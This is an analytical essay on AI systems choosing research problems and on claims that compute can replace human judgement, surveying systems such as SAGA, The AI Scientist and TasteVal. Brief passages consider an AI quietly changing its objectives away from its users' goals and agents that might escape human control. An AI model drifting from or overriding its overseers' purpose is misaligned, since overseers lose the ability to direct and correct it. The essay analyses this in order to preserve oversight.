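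CARL starts each training episode by sampling a goal with three parts: a total amount of material to keep on the grid, a penalty for each intervention, and a set of Lenia rules. It then adds or removes a little material at a time. It loses points when the total strays from the target and whenever it intervenes, but gets none for making solitons. But when the penalty for intervening is high, it loses the fewest points by finding a pattern that maintains itself and so keeps the total steady. Under the rules it had trained on, CARL produced solitons more often than any of the simpler strategies the researchers compared it with. It also produced some under rules it had not trained on, though its success rate varied considerably between sets of rules. A second agent learned to steer existing solitons in a chosen direction.

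Cvjetko and colleagues describe the goals as self-generated, which is true only in a limited sense. CARL draws them uniformly at random from ranges that people set, and does not use learning progress. People also hand-selected the 85 rule sets used in training because those rules support solitons. The researchers acknowledge that even the goal of holding a quantity steady reflects their own intuition about Lenia, and they suggest letting the agent adapt its choice of goals in future. CARL found its own way of making solitons, but people had already decided that solitons were worth making.

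In *Is this machine playing?*, Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026) came much closer to leaving the goals open. They gave thirteen AI agents, all running Claude Opus 4.7, simulated bodies and left each alone on its own copy of a small island for thirty hours. The agents could keep notes in files, and a program told them to continue whenever they stopped, but nobody gave them a task. They built towers, bowled a rock at blocks and ran experiments on the island's physics. Six discovered that a block thrown in mid-jump flies much higher, which the simulator's builders had not known.

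The agents learned things they could use. When the researchers later asked them to put as many objects as possible on the island's highest point, they managed 10.3 on average, compared with 3.5 for new agents running the same model. But one agent had drawn a figure on the ground in each of 25 consecutive hourly sessions, including a butterfly and a sailboat, and never learned to jump onto a platform. Nothing in the set-up favoured learning physics over drawing. People had built the island, chosen to reset it every hour, and written a file describing the agent as curious and easily bored, but they had not supplied any standard for judging what it did.

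### Changing the objective during the search

An agent can also be given a goal and left to work out how to measure success. In *Accelerating Scientific Discovery with Autonomous Goal-evolving Agents*, Du, Yu and colleagues (2025) present SAGA, a system that does this for scientific design problems, such as finding a new antibiotic. They argue that scientists rarely know the right objectives at the start. A program told to maximise one predicted property tends to exploit errors in the prediction and return candidates that score well but an expert would reject at a glance.

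SAGA has an inner loop that searches for candidates and an outer loop that revises the objectives of that search. A user states the goal in ordinary language and can add initial objectives. A language-model agent called the planner proposes objectives that a computer can measure, and an implementer writes code to score candidates against them. The inner loop generates candidates, scores them, keeps the best and repeats. When it finishes, an analyser looks for faults in the results, and the planner uses its report to add objectives or change their weights before the next search.

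In the antibiotic project, SAGA started with objectives such as killing the bacterium *E. coli*, sparing human cells and avoiding the structures of known antibiotics. With these objectives fixed, the inner loop alone produced molecules with high predicted activity that looked much less like usable drugs. The full system, running without human help, detected this conflict and also found that many of the top molecules contained chemical groups that the body tends to break down. The planner added scores for metabolic stability and resemblance to existing drugs, and more of the resulting molecules passed the scientists' evaluation.

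Du and colleagues then made 28 of SAGA's molecules and tested them in the laboratory. Four blocked more than 80% of bacterial growth when combined with a compound that makes the bacteria easier to penetrate. Only one of the four did little harm to human cells at the dose it needed, and the researchers say it still has to become more potent. This is a respectable start for a drug project, but it is weaker evidence that revising objectives helps, because all 28 molecules came from the full system and the comparison with fixed objectives relies on computer scores.

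A second project tested the revised objectives more directly. SAGA designed nanobodies, which are small antibody fragments, to attach to a protein involved in cancer. The researchers tested 24 of them, and three attached. The combined score that SAGA had developed separated these three from the rest (p = 0.03), while none of the standard measures did so alone. With only three successes, this is limited evidence that SAGA's own score matches experiments better than the measures it was given.

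People still decide a good deal, even when SAGA runs on its own. They supply the goal and the kind of object to look for, such as a small molecule. They also write the final evaluation, which SAGA has no access to while it is working. In the less automated modes, scientists also comment on the analysis or approve each new objective. SAGA can't pursue an objective that it can't reliably compute, and it can detect that it is measuring the wrong thing only if it can compute something better. It therefore remains exposed to the McNamara fallacy that Bisht and colleagues warn about.

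### From a research area to a question

Language models can also write research questions directly. The AI Scientist, which Sakana AI released in 2024, did this for machine learning and then carried out the rest of the project, from running the experiments to writing the paper. At first, people gave it a working program, such as one that trains a small language model, and it proposed and tested changes. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2026), published in *Nature*, describes a later version that can write its own starting code.

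A person first names a subfield of machine learning. The system builds an archive of ideas, each with a title, a reason it is interesting and a plan for testing it. It searches the web and Semantic Scholar, a database of academic papers, and discards any idea too close to existing work. It then runs experiments, trying several versions of the code and carrying the best one forward, and writes up the results. An automated reviewer scores the finished paper.

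Yamada and colleagues tested the system by submitting its papers to a workshop at a leading machine-learning conference, with the organisers' permission. They gave it the workshop's theme, the limitations of deep learning, and let it produce ideas and papers. People picked the most promising outputs at each stage and chose three papers to submit. One received an average score of 6.33 from reviewers and would probably have been accepted if the researchers had not withdrawn it, as they had agreed beforehand. The workshop accepted 70% of submissions, and the team judged that none of the three papers was good enough for the main conference.

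Yamada and colleagues point out that the system would have produced the three papers without this human selection, along with many others, and that selecting early only saved money. That is correct, but somebody or something would still have had to pick out those three. Their automated reviewer is the obvious candidate. On papers from 2025, it matched the conference's decisions about as well as human reviewers had matched each other in an earlier study, with a balanced accuracy of 66% in both cases. But it was more lenient, accepting 52% of the papers that the conference had rejected, compared with 17% for human reviewers. This is a serious weakness in a system that produces far more ideas than anyone wants to read, unless computing power is so cheap that the system can test nearly all of them.

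Many similar systems have followed. *ResearchStudio-Idea* (2026) lists several, including Google's AI co-scientist, which proposes hypotheses, and Agent Laboratory, which starts from a person's idea. It also cites a study by Trehan and colleagues of four attempts to produce a machine-learning paper autonomously. Recurring failures in these attempts included declaring success too early and weak experimental taste. The philosopher Petr Jedlička argues in *Quo Vadis?* (2026) that the scientist's role in such projects can shrink to little more than setting the objective, prompting the system and supervising it.

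ScientistTwo, a recent system (Nam, Yoon and colleagues, 2026), relies on a human expert to specify each challenge. In tests, each challenge came from a paper accepted at a leading conference, and the system had to improve on that paper's method. It lists the method's weaknesses, generates ideas for fixing them and ranks the ideas by novelty. It then tries the most novel ones on part of the benchmark, the set of tests used to compare methods. It drops ideas that do much worse than the published method, makes a limited number of repairs to promising ones, and runs the successful ones on the full benchmark.

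ScientistTwo improved on 86 of the 107 papers, by an average of 25.2%. That is a far stronger record of carrying out research than The AI Scientist's one workshop paper, but ScientistTwo has less control over what it researches. People choose the problem, and the system keeps an idea only if it beats a score on benchmarks that people also chose. The AI Scientist's successful paper reported a negative result, which suited a workshop on the limits of deep learning, but ScientistTwo would have discarded that idea because it didn't beat the score.

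A few systems start with data and no question. Amayuelas and colleagues consider one of them, AutoDiscovery, the closest so far to an agent that decides what to investigate. People give it datasets but no research goal. Its language model estimates how likely a hypothesis is to be true, tests the hypothesis on real data, and then estimates again. Hypotheses whose estimates change a lot get a high score, and the search continues from them. The weakness is that a result can change the model's estimate a lot even when specialists already know it.

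Xu and Borrett (2026), in *Beyond AI as Assistants*, met a related problem with CosmoEvolve, a simulated laboratory in which one AI agent supervises several others. They gave it public data from the Atacama Cosmology Telescope and no objective. It chose to check whether the telescope's maps at different frequencies agreed, and wrote a paper that recommended which of the finer details to leave out. Its diagnostics used reference cut-offs at 1200 and 1500 on cosmologists' scale for fineness of detail. The telescope team's own analysis, which includes many checks that CosmoEvolve did not make, supports using the data up to about 5000. Xu and Borrett warn readers not to treat the output as a recommendation. The question was sensible, but the agents lacked the context to see how much of it the telescope team had already dealt with.

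### When the problem is really the system's own

People describe most of these systems as setting their own problems. That may or may not remove human direction, depending on whether the system chose a subgoal of a goal it was given, chose a question within an area it was given, or changed the standard for judging questions.

Suppose the research director of the laboratory with the error-prone model asks for half as many wrong answers on a certain test, with at most a two-point loss of accuracy. The system decides to begin by looking for mistakes in the test's answer key. She may never have thought of that, but whether it was a good idea depends on whether it helps to reach her target honestly. Amayuelas and colleagues accept that choosing subgoals is a genuine form of inquiry, but they argue that systems such as The AI Scientist still work inside a fixed frame that people supply.

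An AI system can therefore choose subgoals and still be under human direction, as long as the goal is definite enough to show which subgoals are better. The goal "make our models more trustworthy" is too vague for that. A system that chose a subgoal for it would be making one of the main decisions about the research while appearing only to follow an instruction.

Now suppose the director assigns an area, such as how models behave when they lack the answer, and the system picks the question. It might study whether models can learn to abstain, or whether users notice when a model sounds unsure. The AI Scientist works this way, as does Fujimura's system, in which agents formulated every question. This takes a decision away from people, but the director still chooses the area and the purpose, and she can stop the work if the questions are poor. She gives up more control when the area is broader,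 and if she assigns "machine learning", she keeps very little besides the power to stop the work.

A change to the standard is the hardest case, because the new standard may measure the same purpose better or serve a different one. SAGA provides an example of the first from a project to design magnets with low supply-chain risk. Users had given it an index of how concentrated the materials' supply was. In a mode where scientists commented on the analysis but did not pick the objectives, SAGA proposed another index that directly penalised rare-earth elements. Du and colleagues think the new index may work better, which they can judge because they know what the original was for.

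It would be different if SAGA had concluded that stronger magnets were worth the supply risk and stopped considering the risk. Nobody could judge this change by the users' goal, because SAGA would have replaced that goal. Similarly, the laboratory's system would still be serving the director's purpose if it raised the penalty for wrong answers after reading complaints from users, but not if it decided that fast answers mattered more than true ones.

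People would stop directing the research as a whole only if an AI system changed the purpose of that research and they either could not reverse the change or never looked for it. Amayuelas and colleagues count an agent as fully open-ended if it originates what it investigates, for example by proposing its own benchmark or fitness function (the formula that scores its attempts). That may be the right standard for curiosity, but it is too low for judging whether people still direct the research, because SAGA constantly writes new scoring formulas to serve a goal that people gave it.

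A system that keeps revising how it measures success could slowly come to pursue a goal that its users would not have chosen, even if each revision looked reasonable given the one before. SAGA's users have some protection, because they wrote the final evaluation themselves and SAGA cannot alter it. A system that also wrote its own final evaluation would lack that protection.

*On the Creativity of AI Agents* (2026) contrasts two kinds of motivation. Engineers now build the first, an artificial curiosity that rewards an agent for exploring on the way to a solution. An agent with the second kind would be interested in a task for its own sake, or would reshape the task to make it more enjoyable. The paper warns that such an agent might do useless work or escape human control, which gives designers a reason not to build one.

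The island agents already did something like this on a small scale. One of them recorded a "50-cycle juggling marathon", then checked its records and found that the throws were too quick to have been real catches. It cancelled the record and tried again under stricter rules. Nobody had asked it to juggle or told it what counted as a catch, so both the problem and the standard were its own. The researchers could allow that because nothing depended on the juggling. A laboratory's GPUs are meant to serve somebody's purposes, and an agent with the same freedom over them could use them for something else.

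## The argument that computing power can replace human judgement

An AI system that sets its own problems can be a poor judge of them and still make progress, provided it can afford to try a great many. Marina Favaro of the Anthropic Institute and Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, rely on this idea in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. They are answering the objection that people still choose which problems to work on, and that this choice may be what matters most. Their reply has four premises:

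1. Most progress in AI is incremental. Researchers scale something up, see what breaks, fix it and try again.
2. AI systems already excel at this kind of work.
3. When execution takes almost no human time, a laboratory can try many more directions, and progress depends mostly on how many experiments it can run and how quickly.
4. Research taste may be one more ability that AI models lack for a while and then acquire, as happened with explaining jokes and solving linguistic riddles.

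Favaro and Clark concede that it is "genuinely unclear" whether today's training methods and model designs could produce the judgement needed to choose problems. They think research would accelerate anyway, because each researcher could direct far more work if AI did everything else. A month earlier, in *Automating AI Research*, Clark (2026) had made a similar prediction. He expected that even relatively uncreative AI systems could advance AI research, though more slowly than systems with original ideas. He also estimated a 60% or higher chance that an AI system could build its own successor without human involvement by the end of 2028.

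The argument's modest conclusion is therefore that computing power can produce most of a field's progress while people keep choosing its direction. The more ambitious conclusion is that computing power can also remove the need for people to choose it.

### How much progress is incremental?

Clark asks whether AI research is more like discovering general relativity or building with Lego. In May 2026 he thought that AI could not yet invent radical new ideas, but that the field seldom needs them. The Transformer, the neural-network design behind today's language models, was one such idea. He sees the work between such ideas as mostly unglamorous engineering, and quotes Thomas Edison's remark that genius is 1% inspiration and 99% perspiration.

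Edison's 1% inspiration and 99% perspiration describe effort, and a small share of the effort can produce most of the gains. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, found evidence that this happened with language models. They estimated how much less compute 2023 methods needed than 2012 methods to train a model to the same performance. They removed recent improvements from a small Transformer and measured how much more compute it then needed. They also trained Transformers and LSTMs, an older kind of network, at several sizes, and extrapolated the difference to 2023 compute budgets.

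| Change | Compute needed fell by a factor of | Share of the total gain |
|---|---|---|
| Replacing LSTMs with Transformers | 352 | 72% |
| Rebalancing model size against training data | 3.7 | 16% |
| The other improvements they counted | 2.6 | 12% |
| All together | about 3,360 | 100% |

Two changes account for 88% of the gain, measured on a logarithmic scale because the factors multiply. Most of the others saved less than a factor of 1.5 each.

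These figures count against the premise, but less than they seem to. The rebalancing corrected an earlier formula, which had led developers to use too little training data as their models grew. Later researchers traced the mistake partly to the small scale of the original experiments. Finding the mistake took careful measurement, which is close to what Favaro and Clark call perspiration. The estimate also leaves out improvements in training data, which Epoch AI suggests may explain most of the progress in AI software. A laboratory can look for better data by training small models on different selections and comparing the results. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that they extrapolated from small models, stopped at 2023, and did not count methods that only keep a large training run from failing.

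Even so, the Transformer alone accounts for 72% of the gain by their estimate, and a laboratory that only tuned its LSTMs would have missed it. The incremental premise describes how researchers spend their time more accurately than where the gains came from. A laboratory that automated only the incremental work would probably improve its existing designs very quickly and then have to wait for a new one. In its reply to the Anthropic essay, Techzine said that the most important improvements in AI are human-made. That is true of the Transformer, but no AI system in 2017 could have invented it.

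### Automating the cycle of breaking and fixing

In an example from Anthropic, a routine software upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, and an engineer gave Claude access to the computing cluster with very little explanation. Claude tested one setting at a time, traced the crashes to an obscure debugging option and confirmed a fix. The work took about two hours instead of the usual two or three days.

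The company also gives each new model some code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run faster without failing any correctness checks. The average speedup was about threefold in May 2025 and about 52-fold by April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make the code four times faster. The speedup depends on how inefficient the original code was, but the comparison with people and with earlier models is fair.

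Success is easy to recognise in both tasks, because the jobs stop crashing or the code runs faster. In Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert objects that research of this kind is too narrow. He argues that a model that scores better on one measure may be no more useful, and that the best researchers make many improvements work together. During his doctorate, he recalls, people were excited about AutoML, a field that tried to automate the search for model designs and settings, but it never changed his job. Clark draws the opposite lesson from much the same history, citing neural architecture search as an early sign that AI can work out which settings to vary.

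PostTrainBench comes closer to testing the whole job. AI agents receive a small language model that has completed only the first stage of training, and must improve its score on a chosen benchmark. According to Clark, the best agents averaged 25% to 28% in April 2026, compared with 51% for the versions produced by professional researchers. Lambert considers even this test too easy, because most of the difficulty is in gaining the last few percentage points without making the model worse at something else.

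Lambert and Clark disagree less than this suggests. Lambert also expects AI to take over basic model research and optimisation, including some design choices. But he doubts that it will soon replace the best researchers, or that getting better at small ideas will lead it to the next big one.

### When human decisions set the pace

If people keep choosing the direction, the time they take limits how much faster research can go. Computer scientists calculate such limits with Amdahl's law:

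*S = 1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p/s)*

Here *p* is the share of the original time taken by the work that gets faster, *s* is how many times faster that work gets, and *S* is how many times faster the whole project becomes.

Suppose the laboratory's project on factual errors takes 100 working days, of which people spend 95 on execution and five on direction. An AI system that works 100 times faster finishes the execution in just under a day, but the director still needs five days. The project now takes 5.95 days, about 17 times faster than before, and direction takes up 84% of that time. If execution took no time, the project would be only 20 times faster. If direction had taken half of the original 100 days, speeding up the rest 100 times would make the project only about twice as fast.

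Favaro and Clark suppose that direction is a single-digit percentage of the work, which would allow a large speedup. But *p* includes only work that gets faster. Even if an AI system writes the training code in minutes, a training run that needs 40 days on the available chips will still take 40 days unless the system finds a more efficient way to train. If 40 of the 95 days of execution could not be shortened, the project would be only about 2.2 times faster.

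Anthropic ran into one such limit when people could not review code as fast as Claude wrote it. The company now has an automated reviewer check every proposed change first. When Anthropic tested this reviewer on old code, it found about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its chatbot's website and missed the rest. A laboratory can therefore raise *p* by automating some of the checking.

A laboratory can also reduce the limit by running more experiments per human decision. The calculation above assumes that the project stays the same size. Suppose it consisted of 95 experiments, each needing its own decision. With the faster system, the laboratory would go from about one experiment a day to 16. But if each decision could launch 100 related experiments, the same five days of deciding would cover 9,500 experiments, which the system could finish in the other 95 days. The laboratory would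 then run 95 experiments a day, a hundred times its original rate.

Computing power can replace human judgement when agents can produce the variations without asking and a program can compare the results. A research director can ask for every penalty between 0.1 and 1 and look only at the one that gives the best score. She can't do the same with 100 studies of what users want if she has to read the interviews and think about each one.

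Lambert doubts that people can keep so many agents busy. A researcher can gain a lot from three or four agents, but few people gain more from 30 or 40, and he thinks hardly anyone could think of 300 or 400 tasks a day. AI systems could set tasks for one another, but he expects them to run into the same problem, because similar models propose similar solutions. That fits the experiment by Bisht and colleagues, in which hypotheses from ten models amounted to fewer than four distinct ideas.

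More experiments also bring diminishing returns. Iyer's *Does AI speed up research?* describes a model by Tom Cunningham and Manish Shetty of METR that compares an AI agent to a robot picking apples. The robot easily clears the low branches and may find apples that people overlooked, but it cannot reach the high branches. On this account, an agent in March 2026 could improve a leading algorithm by about as much as a week of professional work. Running it twice would give less than two weeks' worth of improvement, because the first run would already have made the easy gains.

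### Better judgement or more candidates

How many extra ideas would make up for worse judgement? The following calculation is only an illustration, and its numbers do not come from any real laboratory or AI system. Suppose that the true value of research ideas follows a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, and that value is counted in standard deviations above the average idea. A judge gives each idea a score and picks the highest. The scores correlate with true value at *r*, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one who guesses. The average value of the chosen idea is then:

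*value of the chosen idea = r × (expected maximum of k random draws)*

where *k* is the number of ideas. The factor *r* is there because a top score is partly luck, and the worse the judge, the more of it is luck.

| | Best of 10 ideas | Best of 1,000 | Best of 30,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect judge (*r* = 1) | 1.54 | 3.24 | 4.11 |
| Good judge (*r* = 0.8) | 1.23 | 2.59 | 3.29 |
| Weak judge (*r* = 0.3) | 0.46 | 0.97 | 1.23 |

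The good judge does better with 10 ideas than the weak judge does with 1,000. The weak judge needs roughly 30,000 to match the good judge's 10, because the expected maximum rises very slowly with the number of ideas. Extra ideas also help the good judge more. Going from 10 to 1,000 gains the good judge 1.36 and the weak judge 0.51. A laboratory with plenty of computing power and poor judgement therefore has more reason to improve its judgement than to generate more ideas.

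The weak judge would do better than this if a few ideas were worth far more than the rest, and worse if many of the 30,000 ideas were near-copies.

Drug research may be a real example of this problem. In *When Quality Beats Quantity*, Scannell and Bosley (2016) tried to explain why the inflation-adjusted cost of developing a new drug rose nearly a hundredfold between 1950 and 2010, even though the tools improved enormously. In the 1980s and 1990s alone, the number of drug-like molecules a chemist could make in a year rose perhaps 800-fold. In their mathematical model of drug development, a change of 0.1 in the correlation between a laboratory test and results in patients could matter more than a tenfold or even hundredfold change in the number of molecules screened. When the correlation was very low, screening thousands of times more molecules made almost no difference.

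They suggest that diseases with good laboratory tests got good drugs, which left researchers working on the diseases with poor tests. Their model does not prove this hypothesis about the industry's history, but it does show how a field can screen far more candidates than before and still get less for its money.

### Testing instead of judging

A laboratory doesn't have to guess which idea is best if it can try them all. In the illustration, a perfect test of all 1,000 ideas would find the best one, worth 3.24 on average, even if nobody at the laboratory had any taste. When tests cost too much to run on every idea, somebody has to use judgement to choose which ones to test.

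| How the laboratory chooses from 1,000 ideas | Average value of the result |
|---|---|
| Weak judge picks one, with no tests | 0.97 |
| Perfect tests of ten ideas picked at random | 1.54 |
| Perfect tests of the weak judge's ten favourites | about 2.3 |
| Good judge picks one, with no tests | 2.59 |
| Perfect tests of the good judge's ten favourites | about 3.1 |
| Perfect tests of all 1,000 | 3.24 |

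With ten tests, the weak judge achieves more than twice as much as it does without testing, but still less than the good judge achieves with no tests. With a hundred tests or a thousand, the difference between the judges would shrink and then disappear. The argument therefore depends heavily on how much computing power each test takes.

Few tests are perfect, and an imperfect test has its own *r*, as a judge does. If a test correlates with true value at only 0.3, running it on all 1,000 ideas yields 0.97, the same as using the weak judge. Repeating the test helps if its errors are random, but not if it measures the wrong thing. Scannell and Bosley therefore distinguish a reliable test, which gives the same answer each time, from a valid one, which predicts what the researcher cares about.

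AI laboratories face this problem whenever they try out an idea on a small model. Running the same experiment five times can establish which of two designs is better for small models, but the other may be better for large ones. The Transformer's advantage depended heavily on size. In experiments by Gundlach and colleagues, an LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as a Transformer to reach a modest level of performance and 29 times as much to reach a better one. Extrapolated to 2023 budgets, the ratio was in the hundreds. They warn that some future design might even do worse than existing ones in small tests and better in large ones. An AI system that screened 1,000 designs on small models would discard that one. Training all 1,000 at full size would avoid the mistake but cost far too much, especially when other projects need the same chips.

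Computing power can therefore replace judgement where tests are informative and need little computing power to run. Much of AI research meets both conditions, including making code faster and choosing the penalty for a wrong answer, but inventing a successor to the Transformer may well meet neither.

### Why experiments cannot be skipped

Even a highly intelligent system would need some experiments, because reasoning can only draw out what the existing evidence implies. Suppose the laboratory has two new scoring rules, and everything anyone knows is consistent with either of them making the model abstain on every question. Reasoning can't settle which one does, so somebody has to train a model and look. A better reasoner would need fewer experiments than a person, because it could find the one that separates the possibilities and could learn more from the result.

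Simulation can replace some experiments, and Iyer gives the example of AlphaFold's protein predictions. By 2020, scientists had worked out about 170,000 protein structures by experiment, over about 50 years. Researchers now have more than 200 million predicted structures, and use them to decide which experiments are worth running. The predictions save an enormous amount of work, but AlphaFold learned to make them from structures found in the laboratory. Researchers who design a new protein still have to make it to find out whether it works.

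Mathematics is an exception, because a proof settles a question by reasoning alone. Clark's examples of AI advancing science came mainly from mathematics and computer science, and he acknowledged that these fields might be unusually suited to it. AI systems have proved much harder theorems since he wrote, but this is weak evidence that AI can advance fields where checking an answer requires an experiment.

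AI research is somewhere in between. Its experiments are mostly computations, so a laboratory with more chips can run more of them, whereas a chemist with more chips still has to wait for the reaction. Favaro and Clark's argument is therefore more likely to hold for AI research than for most sciences. But a laboratory that wants people to be able to rely on its model also needs to know what happens when they do, and it can't find that out from computation alone.

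### Learning taste from results that take years

Clark told Axios' *Behind the Curtain* in May 2026 that the technology had always depended on people for ideas, and asked what would happen if it could generate its own. AI systems already write research questions by the hundred, but to replace human judgement they would also have to recognise the good ones, which is harder.

Tong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, tested whether a model can learn to judge research from the scientific community's reactions to it. They collected 720,341 pairs of papers, matched by field and date, in which one paper had many more citations than the other. They showed a language model the titles and abstracts and rewarded it for picking the more cited paper. Training raised its accuracy on new pairs from 70% to 83%. On papers published in 2025, after the training data ended, accuracy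 rose from 72% to 83%. Training only on computer science papers also improved the model's judgement of physics and mathematics papers.

This is good evidence for Favaro and Clark's suggestion that taste is another ability models can acquire. So is the fact that GPT-5.4, a general-purpose model, scored 82% on the main test without this training. But the test is easier than a research director's job, because all the papers described finished work that somebody had already thought worth doing, and the test left out pairs that were close calls. When Tong and colleagues used their judge to train a second model to propose ideas, other AI models preferred its proposals to those of the untrained version about 80% of the time. Nobody carried out the proposed research, so it is unknown whether the ideas were good.

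Citations also take time to accumulate. Tong and colleagues define a paper's impact as all the citations it will ever receive, but they could count only those it had received so far, which is about a year's worth for a paper from 2025. They acknowledge that some papers attract little notice at first and become very influential later. Shechtman faced years of hostility over his crystals before he won the Nobel prize. A model that learns from early citations will tend to favour ideas that catch on quickly, and may learn to pass over work like his.

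The same delay makes taste hard to train through practice. A model can attempt a coding problem thousands of times in a day and find out each time whether it succeeded, but it may take ten years to find out whether a choice of research area was right. Iyer points out that developers cannot rerun the history of technology to train a model. Favaro and Clark similarly note that no amount of intelligence can reveal today what a drug does over decades of use.

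Developers could instead train models on old decisions whose outcomes are known. But those outcomes were probably in the model's earlier training data, so it may recall them without learning to judge. To guard against this, Tong and colleagues checked their results on papers that appeared after the release of the models they started from. This rules out memory as an explanation, but those papers are too recent to have shown their long-term value.

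People face the same delay in finding out whether they chose the right problem. A scientist sees only a few long projects through to the end in a career and has to judge the rest by early signs, much as a model does. The delay therefore doesn't show that human judgement is better, but it does mean that a laboratory with ten times as many GPUs may have to wait just as long to learn whether its choice was right.

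## How well AI steers research on a problem it is given

Once somebody has chosen the problem and a way to score results, researchers can often learn within hours whether they are making progress. This makes it practical to compare AI systems with people, as several groups did in 2026. The AI systems beat experienced researchers in some of these tests and failed badly in others, and one model, Claude Opus 4.8, did both.

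### Reaching the expert's score with less compute

Jaffe and Sherburn built *TasteVal* from eight tasks, which they keep secret so that nobody can train a model on them. They published one task that they had decided not to use. In that task, the Researcher gets about five billion tokens (word fragments) of raw web text in nine languages and must choose 500 million of them for training a small language model. The score is the trained model's error at predicting text, averaged equally across the nine languages. The pool contains 1.2 billion tokens of German but only 12 million of Zulu, so the Researcher has to decide how strictly to filter the German, how often to repeat the Zulu, and which of these choices to test first.

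At least two of the 24 human experts attempted each task, and the best attempt became the standard for that task. The experts had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. They spent 4 to 16 paid hours reading the literature beforehand, and they could not use AI to design experiments or interpret results. The experts and the models sent their experiments to the same Coder and had the same limit of 40 GPU hours.

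Two attempts rarely end with the same score, so Jaffe and Sherburn compare them at the final score of whichever did worse. The worse attempt counts as having used all 40 hours. The better one counts as having used only the hours it needed to reach that score. Then:

*compute multiplier = expert's GPU hours ÷ model's GPU hours*

If a model passes the expert's final score after 16 hours, its multiplier is 40 ÷ 16 = 2.5. If it finishes with a score the expert passed after 10 hours, its multiplier is 10 ÷ 40 = 0.25. Each model makes six attempts at each task, and the researchers take the geometric mean, so that multipliers of 4 and 0.25 average to 1.

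The comparison works badly for models far above or below the expert. For example, a model gets no credit for anything it does after passing the expert's final score. Jaffe and Sherburn therefore compare each model with whichever of three references (GPT-4, the experts or Claude Opus 5.0) is closest to it in release date, then convert the result to a multiple of the experts' efficiency. If a new model is twice as efficient as Opus 5.0, and Opus 5.0 is 1.2 times as efficient as the experts, the new model scores 2.4.

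| Researcher | Compute multiplier (95% interval) | Final score after 40 GPU hours (best expert = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.03 (0.01–0.08) | 0.22 |
| GPT-5 | 0.12 (0.06–0.21) | 0.53 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.28 (0.16–0.54) | 0.70 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.84 (0.45–1.78) | 1.01 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.60 (0.77–3.02) | 1.13 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.72 (0.75–3.70) | 1.09 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.30 (1.15–4.37) | 1.14 |

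Opus 5.5 probably uses compute more efficiently than the best expert, but its advantage could range from slight to more than fourfold. The range is wide mainly because there are only eight tasks, and a model's multiplier often varies enormously between them. Jaffe and Sherburn are more confident in the trend. They estimate that the best models' multiplier doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and has doubled every 3.0 months since, with an interval of 1.7 to 5.0 months.

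Final scores have not sped up in the same way, doubling about every 14.6 months over the whole period. The two trends are compatible because progress on a task usually slows as the easy gains run out. An expert may spend the last 20 hours on small improvements, so a model that is only a little better can pass the expert's final score long before the end. Opus 5.5 needed less than half the expert's compute, yet with the full budget it scored only 14% higher. The multiplier is the right figure for a laboratory short of GPUs, but the final score matters more to a laboratory hoping for results that no person could get, and to anyone whose forecast extrapolates the three-month doubling.

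The models were also much cheaper. An attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, including the GPU, while an expert's cost $9,123.

### Without the metric, and without inventions

Every task came with a fast and accurate measure of progress, which researchers seldom have. To test how much this helped, Jaffe and Sherburn rewrote four tasks so that the Researcher knew there would be a final score but not how it would be calculated. On those tasks, the multipliers fell by roughly half, from 1.12 to 0.54 for Opus 5.0 and from 0.14 to 0.057 for the older Opus 4.5, though neither drop is statistically significant. The experts never attempted the rewritten tasks, so the 0.54 comes from comparing a model without the metric to people who had it, and people might have done just as much worse without it.

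Both models built their own tests. Opus 5.0 often looked for public datasets that resembled what it guessed the hidden test would contain. Opus 4.5 mostly tested itself on training data it had set aside, and those scores often predicted the real score poorly. Guessing how work on a vaguely specified task will be judged is part of research taste, and Opus 5.0 seems to have been better at it.

Jaffe and Sherburn also looked for original ideas by having Claude Fable 5.0 search the literature and sort 540 of the models' final submissions into four classes. A "tuned" submission follows an existing recipe with adjusted settings, a "composed" one combines published parts in a new way, a "modified" one changes the structure of at least one part, and an "invented" one contains a structural part that does not exist in the literature. None of the 540 met the standard for "invented", and neither did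 any of about 1,600 further experiments from the most successful attempts, including failed ones.

The human experts invented nothing either. Of their submissions, 20% were tuned, 72% composed and 8% modified. Combining known methods may be the sensible thing to do when someone has 40 hours on one chip to raise a score, so the lack of inventions doesn't show that the models were less original than people. It does mean that the rapid progress on *TasteVal* came from adapting known ideas, and it leaves open whether any of these models could come up with something like the Transformer.

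The transcripts show what the experts still did better. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check whether an improvement was due to luck. It also tended to put several training runs into one experiment and seldom abandoned an idea partway through. The best human attempts used about 49 experiments and cancelled five of them, while Opus 5.5 used about 24 and cancelled one or two.

Jaffe and Sherburn warn that skill at choosing problems, which they did not test, may be improving more slowly.

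### Picking a better next step

Anthropic tested a smaller decision, what to do next, in more realistic conditions. Its researchers often work with Claude on open-ended investigations, such as finding out why a training run keeps crashing. From sessions between January and March 2026, it collected 129 moments when the researcher took a detour that delayed the answer. It showed various Claude models the work up to each moment and asked what they would do next. Another Claude, which could see how the session turned out, judged whether the model's suggestion was better than what the researcher had done.

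Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, won 51% of these comparisons, and Mythos Preview, its best in April 2026, won 64%. Anthropic points out that the comparisons don't test models fairly against people, because the company chose moments when the person had gone wrong. Even a mediocre adviser will often suggest something better than a choice already known to be poor.

Anthropic also ran the test on 127 moments when the researcher's next move had been strong, and the models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time. This suggests that the judge, itself a Claude, wasn't just favouring Claude's suggestions, since a judge with that bias would have favoured them here too. The result also gives a rough idea of how far the models were from replacing the researcher. If Mythos Preview wins 64% of comparisons when the researcher's decision was bad and 20% when it was good, it would win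 half of all comparisons only if about two thirds of the researcher's decisions were bad.

The rise from 51% to 64% is more informative than either figure alone, because the different models were tested on the same moments. But the judge could see only the results of what the researcher did. Nobody tried the models' suggestions, and some that looked sensible in hindsight might have led to detours of their own.

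### Nine agents and a score to raise

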